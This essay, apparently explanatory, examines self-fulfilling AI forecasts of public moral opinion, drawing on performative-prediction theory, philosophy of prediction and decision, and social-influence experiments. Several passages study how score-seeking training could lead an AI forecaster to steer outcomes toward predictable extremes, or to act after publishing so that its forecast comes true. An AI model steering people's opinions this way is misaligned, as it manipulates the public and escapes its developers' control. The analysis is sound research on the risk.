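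Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, so its AI can observe how often a run follows each forecast. If the AI first publishes 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, so it publishes 47.6% next. The next forecast is 44.6%, and after eleven rounds the forecast is within a percentage point of 10%. If the AI had started at 65%, its forecast would have climbed to 90%. Retraining can only stop at a self-fulfilling forecast, which is what "performatively stable" means here. The 60% forecast is also self-fulfilling but unstable, so retraining moves lower starting forecasts to 10% and higher ones to 90%.

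Retraining therefore leads to honest forecasts in this example, but it never compares them, so the starting point determines which one it reaches. An AI that starts at 50% because it knows nothing about banks ends up predicting calm, and calm mostly follows. An AI that maximises its quadratic score instead forecasts a run with 100% probability, and a run follows about 95% of the time. Both AIs have the same scoring rule and the same depositors, and neither has any preference about banks.

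Oesterheld and colleagues consider the retrained AI probably safer, because it reports its true beliefs and doesn't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to serve a goal. That is an advantage if the worry is an AI that steers the world towards predictability, but it is less reassuring to a depositor whose newspaper's forecasts happened to start at 65%.

When feedback is weak enough, the starting point stops mattering, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that for linear responses this holds even if the response changes from round to round. The standard retraining procedure in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues starts from an arbitrary model, which is harmless when there is only one stable point. For the newspaper, however, that arbitrary choice determines whether a run is likely.

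With several forecasters, the outcome depends on their joint starting position. Mahrous and Di Pietro study systems in which all forecasters retrain simultaneously. If depositors respond to the average of two newspapers' forecasts, and one starts at 50% and the other at 75%, the average of 62.5% is above the border. Both newspapers end up forecasting 90%, although the first would have reached 10% on its own.

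### How score-seeking returns

A small change in the training method can turn a forecaster that fits outcomes into one that steers them. Ordinary fitting moves the forecast towards the observed outcome and ignores how the forecast affected that outcome. Researchers call this a *stop-gradient*, because the calculation of how to adjust the model stops before it reaches the forecast's influence on the world.

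Reinforcement learning with policy gradients has no such barrier. It tries different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. Forecasts that make events predictable score well, so training favours them, even though nobody has told the AI that it can influence anything. The same happens if developers have a model publish random forecasts, learn the average score each one earns, and then use the best. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the incentive can also arise when a team uses ordinary fitting throughout but searches over many training set-ups and keeps whichever earned the highest total score. That search would favour set-ups that produce influential forecasts.

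The difference between score-seeking and retraining matters less when the forecast is of a share and is graded by squared error. Every self-fulfilling forecast then has zero error, so both procedures can end at any of them. The pull towards extremes comes from scoring probabilities against single events.

Betting markets behave more like retraining. In the market model that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse, prices settle close to a self-fulfilling forecast if each trader is small relative to the market. If scientists or the public used such a market to forecast a moral consensus, its price could be just one of several possible self-fulfilling forecasts.

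### Good calibration with the worst possible score

A forecaster could aim for calibration instead of a high score. Perdomo proved that randomising always makes this possible, but also shows how bad the resulting forecasts can be. In his example, publishing any probability up to 50% makes the event one point more likely than the forecast, and publishing any higher probability makes it one point less likely, so no single forecast comes true. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher probability is almost perfectly calibrated, because the two errors cancel.

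This forecaster's average squared error, measured against what actually happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), is about 0.25. No forecast does worse in this example. A forecaster who published 0% or 100% would miss the event's probability by one percentage point, but would have an average squared error of only 0.01 because the event would be nearly impossible or nearly certain.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them, while Oesterheld and colleagues see the incentive to steer as a danger. Part of the disagreement is about what the forecasts are for. Perdomo has in mind predictions of illness and poverty, which people make in order to reduce both. But squared error doesn't favor lower rates. In his example 0% and 100% have the same loss, so a forecaster who steered only to reduce the loss might make the illness almost certain. Perdomo notes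 that developers can instead choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. They would then be choosing the outcome openly, which is easier to defend for heart disease than for a disputed moral question.

Farina and Perdomo's guarantee of a stable lottery over forecasts, described earlier, covers retraining in which each new version learns from all past outcomes, not just the latest batch, which is closer to how developers train models. They also extend the theory to populations that react to the whole history of forecasts, which suits slow-moving opinion better. For these populations, they guarantee that in the long run no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower average error on the outcomes that occurred. An AI whose forecasts stayed near either 22% or 78% for decades could meet this standard. Farina and Perdomo leave open what conditions would make stable forecasts also optimal.

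When an AI learns from single events, which self-fulfilling forecast it settles on can depend on luck. Suppose the newspaper's AI starts at 50% and then publishes the fraction of past cases in which there was a run. The first case has a 47.6% chance of being a run. If it is, the AI publishes 100%, and the chance of a run in the next case rises to 94.6%. If it isn't, the AI publishes 0%, and the chance falls to 8.1%. Later surprises could still reverse the direction, but two identical AIs can end up with opposite forecasts because of one early event.

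### From ideal forecasters to language models

The theorems describe a forecaster that has definite beliefs about how the public will respond and either maximises a known score or follows a known update rule. A language model learns mainly by predicting text that already exists, and its forecasts had no effect on that text. The theorems therefore don't establish that a language model will push moral opinion towards whichever extreme is easiest to predict.

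Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of the researchers behind the scoring-rule results, discuss this gap in a post on oracle AI. A model that maximises its expected score and a model that reports its estimated probabilities would do equally well on historical data, because the two policies differ only when forecasts influence events. Suppose announcing an 80% chance of an outcome would make it 80% likely, and announcing 30% would make it 30% likely. The first model would announce 80%. The second could announce either and would need another tiebreaker, perhaps choosing the first self-fulfilling forecast it found. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect the second kind of model, because maximising the score takes extra calculation that doesn't improve performance in training. This is a conjecture, and they offer no experiment to support it.

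Applying the retraining results to a forecast for 2046 raises a different problem, because one round takes twenty years. The first forecast would have had its full effect by the time developers could compare it with the outcome. However, a model could go through the rounds in its own reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI that tries to match its forecast to its beliefs about the world, while those beliefs keep changing to account for the forecast. This process can settle only on a self-fulfilling forecast. If a model reasoned this way, its first guess could serve the same role as the newspaper's starting point, and would probably reflect what the training text suggests people already expect.

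Developers also train language models further after the text-prediction stage, often for qualities other than forecasting accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that a trained model may pursue something other than the score it was trained on. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a model that tries to be accurate when it makes a forecast from one that tries to turn out accurate in hindsight. Both would look the same on historical data, but if the second can act as well as answer questions, it would have a reason to help its forecast come true after publishing it.

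A basic test would be to describe the bank's response function to a model, ask for a forecast, and see whether it answers 10%, 60%, 90% or 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues ran their simulations on mathematical functions, and Perdomo's results are proofs, so neither shows which answer a deployed model would give.

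## Whether forecasting turns into choosing

An AI that could publish either 20% or 70% and be right both times seems to be doing something other than forecasting. One argument concludes that on questions like this, forecasting collapses into choosing. It has four steps:

1. A forecast should match the evidence about the outcome.
2. When people react to a forecast, the evidence about the outcome depends on which forecast they receive.
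3. On some questions, several forecasts would each match the evidence equally well once published.
4. So on those questions, something other than the evidence settles which forecast the AI gives.

Before the AI in the opening case publishes a forecast, its evidence supports only the claims that the share will be 70% if it publishes 70% and 20% if it publishes 20%. The AI can't determine from these claims which figure to publish.

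The "something other than the evidence" in this conclusion might be a preference for one future, a rule that the developers wrote down, or a number left over from training, and only the preference looks much like choosing. The four steps support only the first of three claims that are easy to confuse. *Underdetermination* is the claim that accuracy doesn't settle which self-fulfilling forecast to give. *Agency* is the claim that the forecaster selects one because of reasons in favour of publishing it. *Answerability* is the claim that someone owes the public a justification for the forecast and its effects.

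### Predictions, orders and intentions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a doctor telling a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take the patient to the operating theatre. The doctor is telling the patient what is about to happen and also giving the nurse an order. The sentence will probably come true, largely because the doctor said it.

The wording doesn't show whether someone is predicting or deciding. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, locates the difference in the person's reasons. Someone who predicts losing a match relies on evidence, such as the opponent's strength, while someone who decides to throw the match considers what losing would gain, such as saving energy. Both expect to lose, but the first has answered whether they will lose and the second whether to lose.

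An AI asked about 2046 also has to predict what share of adults will endorse the view and decide which figure to publish. People usually don't notice the decision, because a forecaster who knows what will happen can just say so. But when either of two figures would prove accurate if published, the AI can know exactly how the public would respond to each and still not know which to publish.

David Velleman built a theory of free will on the doctor's position in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989). As Fernandes explains in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016), Velleman's doctor may know exactly where the nurse will take the patient. He would still be right if he named another room, within reason, because the nurse would go there instead. The doctor can therefore assert any of several incompatible things "without risk of being wrong", which Velleman called epistemic freedom. He thought people have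 the same freedom about their own actions, because he took an intention to be a belief that makes itself true. In his view, people mistake this freedom for a deeper ability to do otherwise.

That deeper ability may not exist. In a passage that Holton quotes in the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman points out that the present state of the world and the laws of nature might fix the future completely without fixing how someone must describe it to be right. For example, a computer program that always returns 70% was never going to return 20%, but 20% would also have come true. Epistemic freedom therefore supports underdetermination, but it doesn't establish agency, because even a program that can't weigh reasons may have it.

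Fernandes objects that even if a belief would be justified once someone held it, that doesn't justify forming it. In her example, a boy called Carlo has noticed that he gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him, within reason. This happens because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If Carlo came to believe that he would get a toy bear, he would get one, and he would then have good evidence for the belief. But until he believes it, he has no more evidence for a bear than for any other toy, and finding out about his mother's role doesn't change that. Fernandes also argues that Velleman's account depends on an unexplained ability to form beliefs at will, when beliefs normally respond to evidence.

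This is a good objection to Velleman's account of intention, but it doesn't apply to published forecasts. Publishing is an action, and an AI can decide to publish 70% without already believing that the share will be 70%. It only needs to believe that if it publishes 70%, the share will be 70%, and its evidence supports that belief. The collapse argument is therefore stronger for public forecasts than for private beliefs, although the philosophical debate has mostly been about beliefs.

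### Whether evidence permits more than one answer

A related debate is about *Uniqueness*, the thesis that two people with the same total evidence can't both be ideally rational if they take different attitudes to the same claim. Matthew Kopec argued against it in 2015, using beliefs that come true when a group holds them. Ross, in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* (2021), quotes a simpler case from Kopec and Michael Titelbaum, in which God offers to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if a person believes it will, and to keep it dry if the person believes it won't. God doesn't say what will happen if the person suspends judgment. Whichever belief the person forms is certain to be true, so the evidence seems to permit both.

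Raleigh (2017), in *Another Argument Against Uniqueness*, defends a general principle behind such cases, roughly that someone may believe a claim if they know that believing it would give them a true belief. He extends the principle to degrees of belief, which brings it closer to forecasts. Ross rejects four other alleged counterexamples to Uniqueness but concedes the Canberra case, and he limits Uniqueness to attitudes whose accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone comes to hold them. He thinks this limit weakens the thesis little, because the main motive for Uniqueness is to rule out arbitrary beliefs, and self-fulfilling beliefs aren't arbitrary in the way its defenders object to.

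Others say that the norms of rational belief don't govern beliefs that make themselves true. This doesn't refute the collapse argument either, because something other than those norms would then have to determine which belief to hold.

Ross's reassurance about arbitrariness is less convincing when a belief affects other people. The believer can't be wrong about Canberra, but a farmer there and a couple planning an outdoor wedding would care which belief the believer held, and they have no say in it.

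### Treating a forecast as an act

If the evidence permits several forecasts, a theory of rational action might still pick one. Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a degree of belief as an act and recommends the one with the highest expected accuracy. In 2013 Hilary Greaves examined cases in which a belief affects whether it is true. In one of them, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of landing safely equals his degree of belief that he will. Every degree of belief is then self-fulfilling. Suppose the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the gap between his belief and the outcome, counting a safe landing as 100% and a fall as 0%. A belief of 50% then has an expected penalty of 0.25, a belief of 90% has one of 0.09, and certainty has an expected penalty of zero. The theory therefore recommends certainty, but certainty of falling is as accurate as certainty of landing,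 so it doesn't favour either.

The theory comes in two versions. The *evidential* version rates a belief by how accurate it is likely to be, given that the person has adopted it. The *causal* version counts only what adopting the belief would cause. The two versions agree about Bob, because his confidence helps cause his landing. They also agree about an AI that publishes one national forecast, where 20% and 70% tie if accuracy is measured by squared error.

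The two versions disagree if the AI answers the question separately in a million conversations. One answer has almost no effect on national opinion, so an AI that reasoned causally would treat the other answers as fixed. If it expected them all to be 70%, 70% would be the only accurate answer in this conversation. It would never find more than one accurate answer in any single conversation, even though its answers together determined which future came about. An AI that reasoned evidentially would treat saying 20% here as strong evidence that it says 20% everywhere, because the same model gives all the answers, so either 20% or 70% could be accurate.

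Greaves's best-known case shows a further problem with maximizing accuracy. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children are waiting in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and the less confident she is that the first child is there, the more likely they are to come out. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and if she is certain that it isn't, they all come out. Believing that the child is there gives Emily a total expected penalty of 2.5, because her best forecast for each of the other ten is 50%. Denying it gives her a penalty of 1 for being wrong about the first child, and none for the other ten, because she can be certain that they will come out. Both versions of the theory recommend denying it, and Greaves concluded that this approach doesn't capture the ordinary idea of rational belief.

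Similarly, an AI that forecasts many connected opinions and maximizes its total accuracy would publish one false forecast about food if doing so made ten other opinions much easier to predict.

Emily seems to go wrong by changing the world to suit her beliefs. A 1992 review of Velleman's *Practical Reflection* describes this as one of two ways to get true beliefs. The other is to change one's beliefs to suit the facts. Some philosophers reply to Greaves that only the fit of beliefs to facts should count. That helps with Emily, because there is already a fact about the child in front of her. It gives no guidance to Bob, whose chance of landing depends on how confident he becomes. A forecaster asked about 2046 is more like Bob.

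An AI that applied either version of the theory would compare possible forecasts by their results, which is a kind of choosing even if accuracy is the only result it counts. So epistemic decision theory supports the claim of agency, but only for forecasters that actually reason this way.

### Evidence about the forecaster's own answer

The evidence may favour one figure before publication, because the AI knows something about its own behaviour. If its record shows that it always publishes the higher of two available figures, it has good evidence that it will publish 70%, and therefore that the share will be 70%.

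This only works if something else has already determined what the AI will say, such as its training or a written rule. Suppose instead that it will publish whatever its evidence supports. The evidence supports 70% if the AI is going to publish 70%, which it will do if the evidence supports 70%. The same reasoning works for 20%, so it can't favour either. Averaging the two doesn't help, because a forecast of 45% would be wrong once published.

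Philosophers disagree about whether knowing one's own decision in advance leaves anything to decide. According to Fernandes, Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. In Levi's view, people can only deliberate about options that their beliefs haven't ruled out. Hieronymi thinks that a confident prediction and an open decision can coexist. For example, a person might trust a friend's prediction that they will adopt a child, before they see the reasons for adopting that the friend expects them to see. They would still have to make the decision. She argues that deciding is pointless when no decision would affect the outcome. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, the patient has nothing to decide about it, even though the outcome is uncertain.

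Hieronymi's distinction seems more useful for AI. Engineers may be able to predict a model's answer perfectly by running a copy of it, but they wouldn't learn from this whether the model weighed any reasons. A better test is whether its answer would have changed if the reasons for publishing it had changed. A model that would have given 70% whatever the consequences isn't choosing, even if it couldn't predict its own answer.

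### When uncertainty breaks the tie

The argument fails at step 3 for most forecasters on most questions, because their influence is too weak to make more than one forecast self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the response function's slope is below 1 everywhere, there is a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the self-fulfilling one, although this limit becomes useless as the slope approaches 1.

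Uncertainty can also leave a single best forecast when influence is strong. In the earlier example, 60% of adults follow the forecast, and it takes predicted support of about 50% to win over half of them. Suppose the AI thinks 60% is as likely as 50% to be the level needed. Its best low forecast is then about 21%, with a typical error of 0.6 points. Its best high forecast is about 76%, with a typical error of nearly 3 points, because support falls further short of the forecast if the followers are harder to persuade. The AI would therefore expect the low forecast to be more accurate. If it had been unsure between 50% and 40% instead, it would have expected the high one to be more accurate.

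This is a real gap in the argument, since the forecasts no longer match the evidence equally well. But it would be odd to let a difference of about two points in expected error determine whether a fifth or three quarters of adults come to think that raising animals for food is wrong. That difference reflects only which response the AI can predict more precisely, not whether the view is right or whether people would be better off holding it. A developer who chose a forecast on this basis would need a reason other than accuracy for giving two points so much weight.

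### Silence and hedging

An AI could also decline to answer. In the worked example, endorsement is 35% if the AI stays silent, 22% after the low forecast and 78% after the high one. An AI that knows the response function knows the result of silence too. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards picking among self-consistent answers as an act, and treats a refusal as one more possible output with its own reaction.

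The AI has a moral reason to stay silent. Silence leaves people roughly where they would have been without the AI, and many would hold its owners less responsible for that result than for one caused by a forecast. But this reason does not matter to a forecaster who cares only about accuracy, because silence is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

The 35% figure also assumes that people weren't expecting a forecast. If a trusted AI has published one every year and then stops, or answers every question about 2046 except the one about animals, people will guess at the reason. Some may conclude that the AI's owners dislike the answer, and may react to what they suppose it was.

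Hedging has similar problems. People would also respond to the forecast "either 20% or 70%, depending on how people respond," even though it may seem complete and honest. If they averaged the two figures and reacted as they would to a forecast of 45%, the survey would find 38%, and the hedged forecast would be false. An AI could look for a vague statement that stays true after people hear it. If it found several, with different effects on opinion, it would again have to choose one.

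### When nobody picks the forecast

Sometimes nobody compares the possible futures. If a forecaster keeps publishing the latest outcome as its next forecast, its starting figure determines its final one. Suppose an AI does this, and its starting figure came from what its training text happened to contain. The final forecast is still only one of several that would have been accurate, so underdetermination holds. But the AI hasn't exercised agency, because it never considered any reason for publishing one figure rather than another.

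The question then is whether the people who built and released the forecasting system are answerable. If a health minister flips a coin to decide which of two towns gets a hospital, the residents of the other town can ask why the minister used a coin. Developers who know that the starting figure matters but leave it to chance are open to the same question.

Developers who don't know that a different forecast would also have come true have a better excuse, at least at first, because they can't learn this from a record of accurate forecasts. But a company can know that millions of people trust its forecasts without knowing how they would respond to every possible one, and knowing about that trust is enough reason to investigate before releasing a forecast.

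A forecaster can also be answerable when only one forecast would be accurate. Suppose the only accurate forecast about a weak bank is that it will fail, and that publishing this forecast would cause the failure. If a newspaper printed it, depositors could still ask why the newspaper printed any forecast. People are answerable for influence that they know about, or should know about, and could use differently. When several forecasts would be accurate, the newspaper loses the excuse that it printed the only accurate one.

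The three claims therefore get different answers depending on how a forecast comes about:

| What determines the published figure | Does accuracy settle it? | Does the AI exercise agency? | Who has to answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one forecast would come true | Yes | No | Whoever decided to publish |
| Repeated correction from an arbitrary start | No | No | Developers who left the start to chance |
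| A written rule, such as "take the lowest" | No | Little, if it only applies the rule | Whoever wrote or approved the rule |
| The AI's comparison of the possible futures | No | Yes | Developers and operators, and possibly the AI |

The last row includes "possibly" because weighing reasons may not be enough to make something answerable. People who answer for a decision can usually explain it truthfully, accept blame and put things right, but it is unclear how far an AI can do any of these. Even if it can, the company that gave it a large audience is still answerable.

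### What is left to forecast

Forecasting does not turn entirely into choosing, because which forecasts would come true depends on the population, and an AI can be wrong about that. In the worked example, only nine of the 101 whole-number forecasts from 0% to 100% would be within one percentage point of the outcome: 21 to 23%, 49 to 51% and 77 to 79%.

Two fifths of adults in the example ignore the forecast, and they are evenly split on the view, so no forecast, accurate or not, can bring endorsement below 20% or above 80%. An AI designed to promote the view couldn't make it unanimous by predicting unanimity.

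Finding the self-fulfilling forecasts takes ordinary forecasting skills. The AI has to estimate how many people will hear the figure, how much they care what others think, and what they would have believed otherwise. If it publishes 90% and the result is 74%, it has misjudged the public, and better data could have corrected the error. But if it publishes 20% when 70% would have been just as accurate, and people have reason to regret the result, better data about the public's response wouldn't have helped.

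## Experiments on whether announced majorities create real ones

Social scientists have measured for decades how people respond when they hear what others think. Most experimenters tell participants how many people have already chosen something, rather than forecasting how many will. Plotting the support that follows against the support announced still gives the same kind of curve as a response function.

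Dividing the change in opinion from its baseline by the difference between the announcement and that baseline gives a ratio that can be compared across experiments. In the opening table, the baseline was 45%. The forecast of 90% was 45 points higher and raised endorsement by 29 points, a ratio of 0.64. The forecast of 70% was 25 points higher and raised endorsement by 25 points, a ratio of 1. An announcement above the baseline comes true if the ratio is 1, and opinion falls short of it if the ratio is lower. Because the ratio is an average over the whole distance from the baseline to the announcement, it can be well below 1 even if part of the curve has a slope above 1.

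### Songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a music website, often called the Music Lab, that split its visitors into separate "worlds" to test whether a hit song would have flopped with different early listeners. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each of the two experiments had eight worlds with download counts, and in the second the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

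In all sixteen worlds with download counts, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among people choosing independently. A song's share also varied more from world to world than chance would explain, especially with the ranked list. The best songs, judged by independent downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

If those differences had lasted, each world's chart would have been a self-fulfilling announcement. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, doubts that they would have lasted. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each half with those of the independent listeners. The later half matched more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the correlations rose from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81,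 while a sample of independent downloads of the same size would have had a correlation of 0.79. The worlds still differed somewhat when the experiments ended, so he can't rule out that some differences would have lasted.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up by Salganik and Watts, comes closer to testing a false announcement. After a start-up period, the site inverted the download counts, so that the most popular song appeared with the count of the least popular one, and so on down the list. The experiment had 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt examined the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse song, and found that the better one was regaining ground in every pair. Among the later half of participants, the best song was again downloaded more than the worst, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in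 the other.

The two accounts seem to conflict mostly because they use different standards. The false counts increased downloads of weak songs, but not enough to keep the announced lead intact, so the effect was between 0 and 1 points per point. Much of the literature calls any effect above 0 a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is a far weaker standard than requiring the forecast to turn out accurate.

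### Announced leads that shrank

Van de Rijt found the same pattern in older experiments that made one option look more popular than it deserved. For example, Margetts and colleagues asked people to sign petitions for good causes. 62% were willing to sign when a petition seemed to have fewer than 100 signatures, and 67% when it seemed to have over a million. If those two petitions were rivals, the popular one would start with 99% of the signatures and attract 52% of the new ones. The table puts this result and several others on the same scale, with a baseline of 50% wherever the options were equally good.

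| What people chose between | Baseline | Announced share | Resulting share | Points moved per point announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | 50% | 99% | 52% | 0.04 |
| Online product reviews | 50% | 100% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Seven pairs of pictures, tunes and ideas | 37% | 93% | about 50% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 50% | 100% | 66% | 0.3 |
| Crowdfunding projects | 50% | 100% | 89% | 0.8 |

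The crowdfunding result is much larger than the others. Researchers gave some new projects four donations and others none, and the first group attracted about eight times as many further donations. But projects with four early donations didn't do significantly better than projects with one, so perhaps people were just reluctant to be the first backer. In the wine experiment, participants tasted the same wine under two labels after seeing four fake ratings that all favoured one label. They also compared that wine with one containing vinegar, and only 17% agreed with fake ratings that favoured the wine with vinegar.

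The slope was closer to 1 in an experiment by Goeree and colleagues. Participants drew a ball from one of two urns, saw what earlier participants had guessed, and guessed which urn was being used. They earned money for being right, and in theory they should often have ignored their own ball and copied the others. When about 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, 57% of the next guesses were wrong, and when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next were. The slope between those two levels is roughly 0.8.

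Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s show why it is risky to rely on the slope alone. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after five to eight accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, which cut the wrong majority from 100% to about 87.5%, they went along only 9% of the time. The curve therefore rises 28 points in 12.5, a slope above 2, but stays far below the diagonal. A group that kept hearing its own latest answers would soon get the lines right, although someone who measured only the steep part of the curve might expect several self-fulfilling forecasts.

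Most of these experiments ended too early to show where opinion would settle, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. He paid 5,068 people recruited online to make seven deliberately hard choices, such as between two wallpapers, two unknown artworks or two film stars running for president. Among people who saw no counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option (37% on average). Most of the others saw counts that began with a fake lead of about 93% for that option.

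The first 100 people to see the fake lead chose the option about half the time. Measured against the full 93%, their choices shifted by 0.23 percentage points for each point added to the displayed share. But their choices were also added to the count, so the lead they saw averaged nearer 82%, which raises the estimate to about 0.3. The next 100 people saw a smaller lead and followed it less. All seven options ended up in the minority.

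Two of the seven choices turned out differently when van de Rijt restricted what people could see. In this version, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the computer recorded it as the new participant's choice. The less popular film star received 54% of choices, compared with 40% in the control group, and the less popular environmental proposal received 55%, compared with 31%. Van de Rijt concludes that bad choices persist mainly because people can't easily reach the alternatives, and less because they like to follow a crowd. People may also go to an AI that predicts views on eating animals to hear the arguments. If so, what it leaves out of its other answers could affect opinion more than the forecast it publishes.

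### Parties that swapped sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to study American party politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, and found that political opinions did lock in. They recruited 4,581 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments with ten worlds each. Participants agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements chosen because few people had firm views on them, such as those on robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, but not the other two, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

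Seeing the party lines widened the gap between the parties. In the first experiment, the gap averaged 29 points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 among the rest, compared with 10 and 8 points in the worlds without this information. The direction of the gap was close to random. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another, and for any two worlds the chance that the parties would swap was 49%. The split among the first ten people to answer predicted the split among everyone after them well, with a correlation of 0.67. Macy and colleagues knew of van de Rijt's work and looked for signs that the worlds were converging as more people answered, but found none.

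The experiment measured the gap between the parties, not consensus in the sense used so far. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement in one world, and the reverse is true in another. Overall support is 50% in both, so a national forecast could have one accurate value while a forecast for each party had two. Opinion within the parties did vary, though, when Macy and colleagues compared pairs of worlds. One party's majority had changed sides in 40% of cases, and both parties' majorities had in 20%.

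In their second experiment, Macy and colleagues had participants choose the best explanation for their party's position, then predict which party would be more likely to agree with the statement, with a $100 prize at stake, and only then give their own view. They expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but the influence weakened. In the worlds that showed the party lines, 38% of predictions went against the trend participants had just seen. Later answers now had a correlation of only 0.42 with the first ten, compared with 0.69 with answers from the worlds without party information. Macy and colleagues suspect that looking for an explanation had turned people's attention to the statement itself. If so, a forecast may have less power over people who also consider why it might be true.

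### A jump at fifty per cent

Macy and colleagues attribute their disagreement with van de Rijt to what participants saw. He displayed exact counts, so each person who defied the majority made it look slightly smaller to the next. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, so the signal stayed equally strong until the other party took the lead.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *The marginal majority effect* by drawing response curves for both experiments and a third, in which Frey and van de Rijt had groups of up to 100 people answer 30 trivia questions. On many questions the curve was fairly flat except near 50%, where it jumped. People responded much more to whether an option was ahead than to how far ahead it was.

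They also worked out that the less appealing view can hold a lasting majority if the jump is larger than the gap in appeal. Suppose that when two views look equally popular, 45% of people choose the first and 55% the second, a gap of 10 points, and that the curve is flat apart from a jump of 14 points at the middle. Support for the first view is then 38% whenever people hear that it is behind and 52% whenever they hear that it is ahead, so forecasts of 38% and 52% both come true. With a jump of 8 points, the two levels would be 41% and 49%. Only a forecast of 41% would then come true, because announcing a majority would produce a minority. The less appealing answer won in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where the jump was larger than the gap, and for 5 of the 29 where it wasn't.

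This accounts for van de Rijt's results quite well. On five of his seven questions, support rose by between 7 and 23 points from the interval just below 50% to the one just above it. The centres of those intervals are 10 points apart, so the slope there was between 0.7 and 2.3. Some of his curves were therefore steep enough near 50% to allow more than one stable outcome, yet each had only one. The gaps in appeal between the options ranged from 18 to 38 points, and the largest jumps happened to occur on questions with large gaps. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think he would probably have seen lock-in too if the options had been more evenly matched.

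These curves also suggest that the stable forecasts an AI could choose between would probably be closer together than the 22% and 78% in the worked example. That example used a smooth S-shaped curve, which tends to produce several self-fulfilling forecasts only when influence is very strong, and the outcomes are then far apart. If the curve is instead flat on both sides of a jump, the gap between the two outcomes equals the height of the jump. The largest jump on van de Rijt's questions was 23 points, which could give an AI a choice between something like 40% and 63%.

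The form of a forecast may also matter. The people in the opening case asked whether *most* adults would come to think that raising animals for food is wrong. A yes-or-no answer from an AI resembles the party labels in Macy's experiment, and a percentage resembles van de Rijt's counts. A yes-or-no forecast seems more likely than a percentage to come true whichever answer the AI gives.

### Conventions and committed minorities

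Unlike a choice of wallpaper, a choice of word is more useful when other people make the same one. Researchers study such conventions with naming games, in which players meet in pairs and score if they choose the same name. Once everyone uses one name, the experimenters add a committed minority that always uses another. Centola and colleagues (2018) did this with human players and estimated that the minority must make up about 25% of the group to convert the rest.

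Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. They paired 24 copies of one model at random each round. Each copy picked a letter from a list, gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch, and had a memory of its last five rounds. They prompted the model to predict a player's next move as if watching from outside, then used the prediction as the move. Each forecast was therefore also the event it forecast, and any letter would have been right as long as every copy predicted it.

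With all four models they tried, the whole population settled on one letter. The choice of letter wasn't random, even when single copies showed no preference at the start. One Llama 3.1 agent developed an asymmetry after a few rounds. When it had played M then Q and missed both times, it chose M next in 85% of cases, but when it had played Q then M and missed both times, it chose Q next in only 45%. Small biases like this repeatedly pushed populations towards the same letter. An accident of training therefore determined which letter won, and a developer who tested only the first answers of single copies would have missed it.

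The committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with one model (a single agent among 48) to 67% with another. Letters that a model tended to favour took more agents to dislodge, and one model's populations even dropped their less favoured letter without any committed agents. These percentages are a poor guide to human groups. Ashery and colleagues don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently and with bias in social simulations. The same paper also cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues (2021) in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point. A forecaster might therefore be able to estimate the boundary between basins without publishing a forecast to find it.

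It is hard to estimate from tipping experiments how many points of real support each point of announced support creates, because the committed minority in them acts and doesn't announce anything. The experiments do show that when people want to match each other, a few extra committed players can move a group from mixed support to near unanimity. A forecast could have the same effect if it persuaded enough people to switch and stay switched. But players in a naming game have no reason to care which name wins, whereas someone who thinks that eating animals is wrong has a reason to go on thinking so even if no one else agrees.

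### Forecasts, trends and AI announcers

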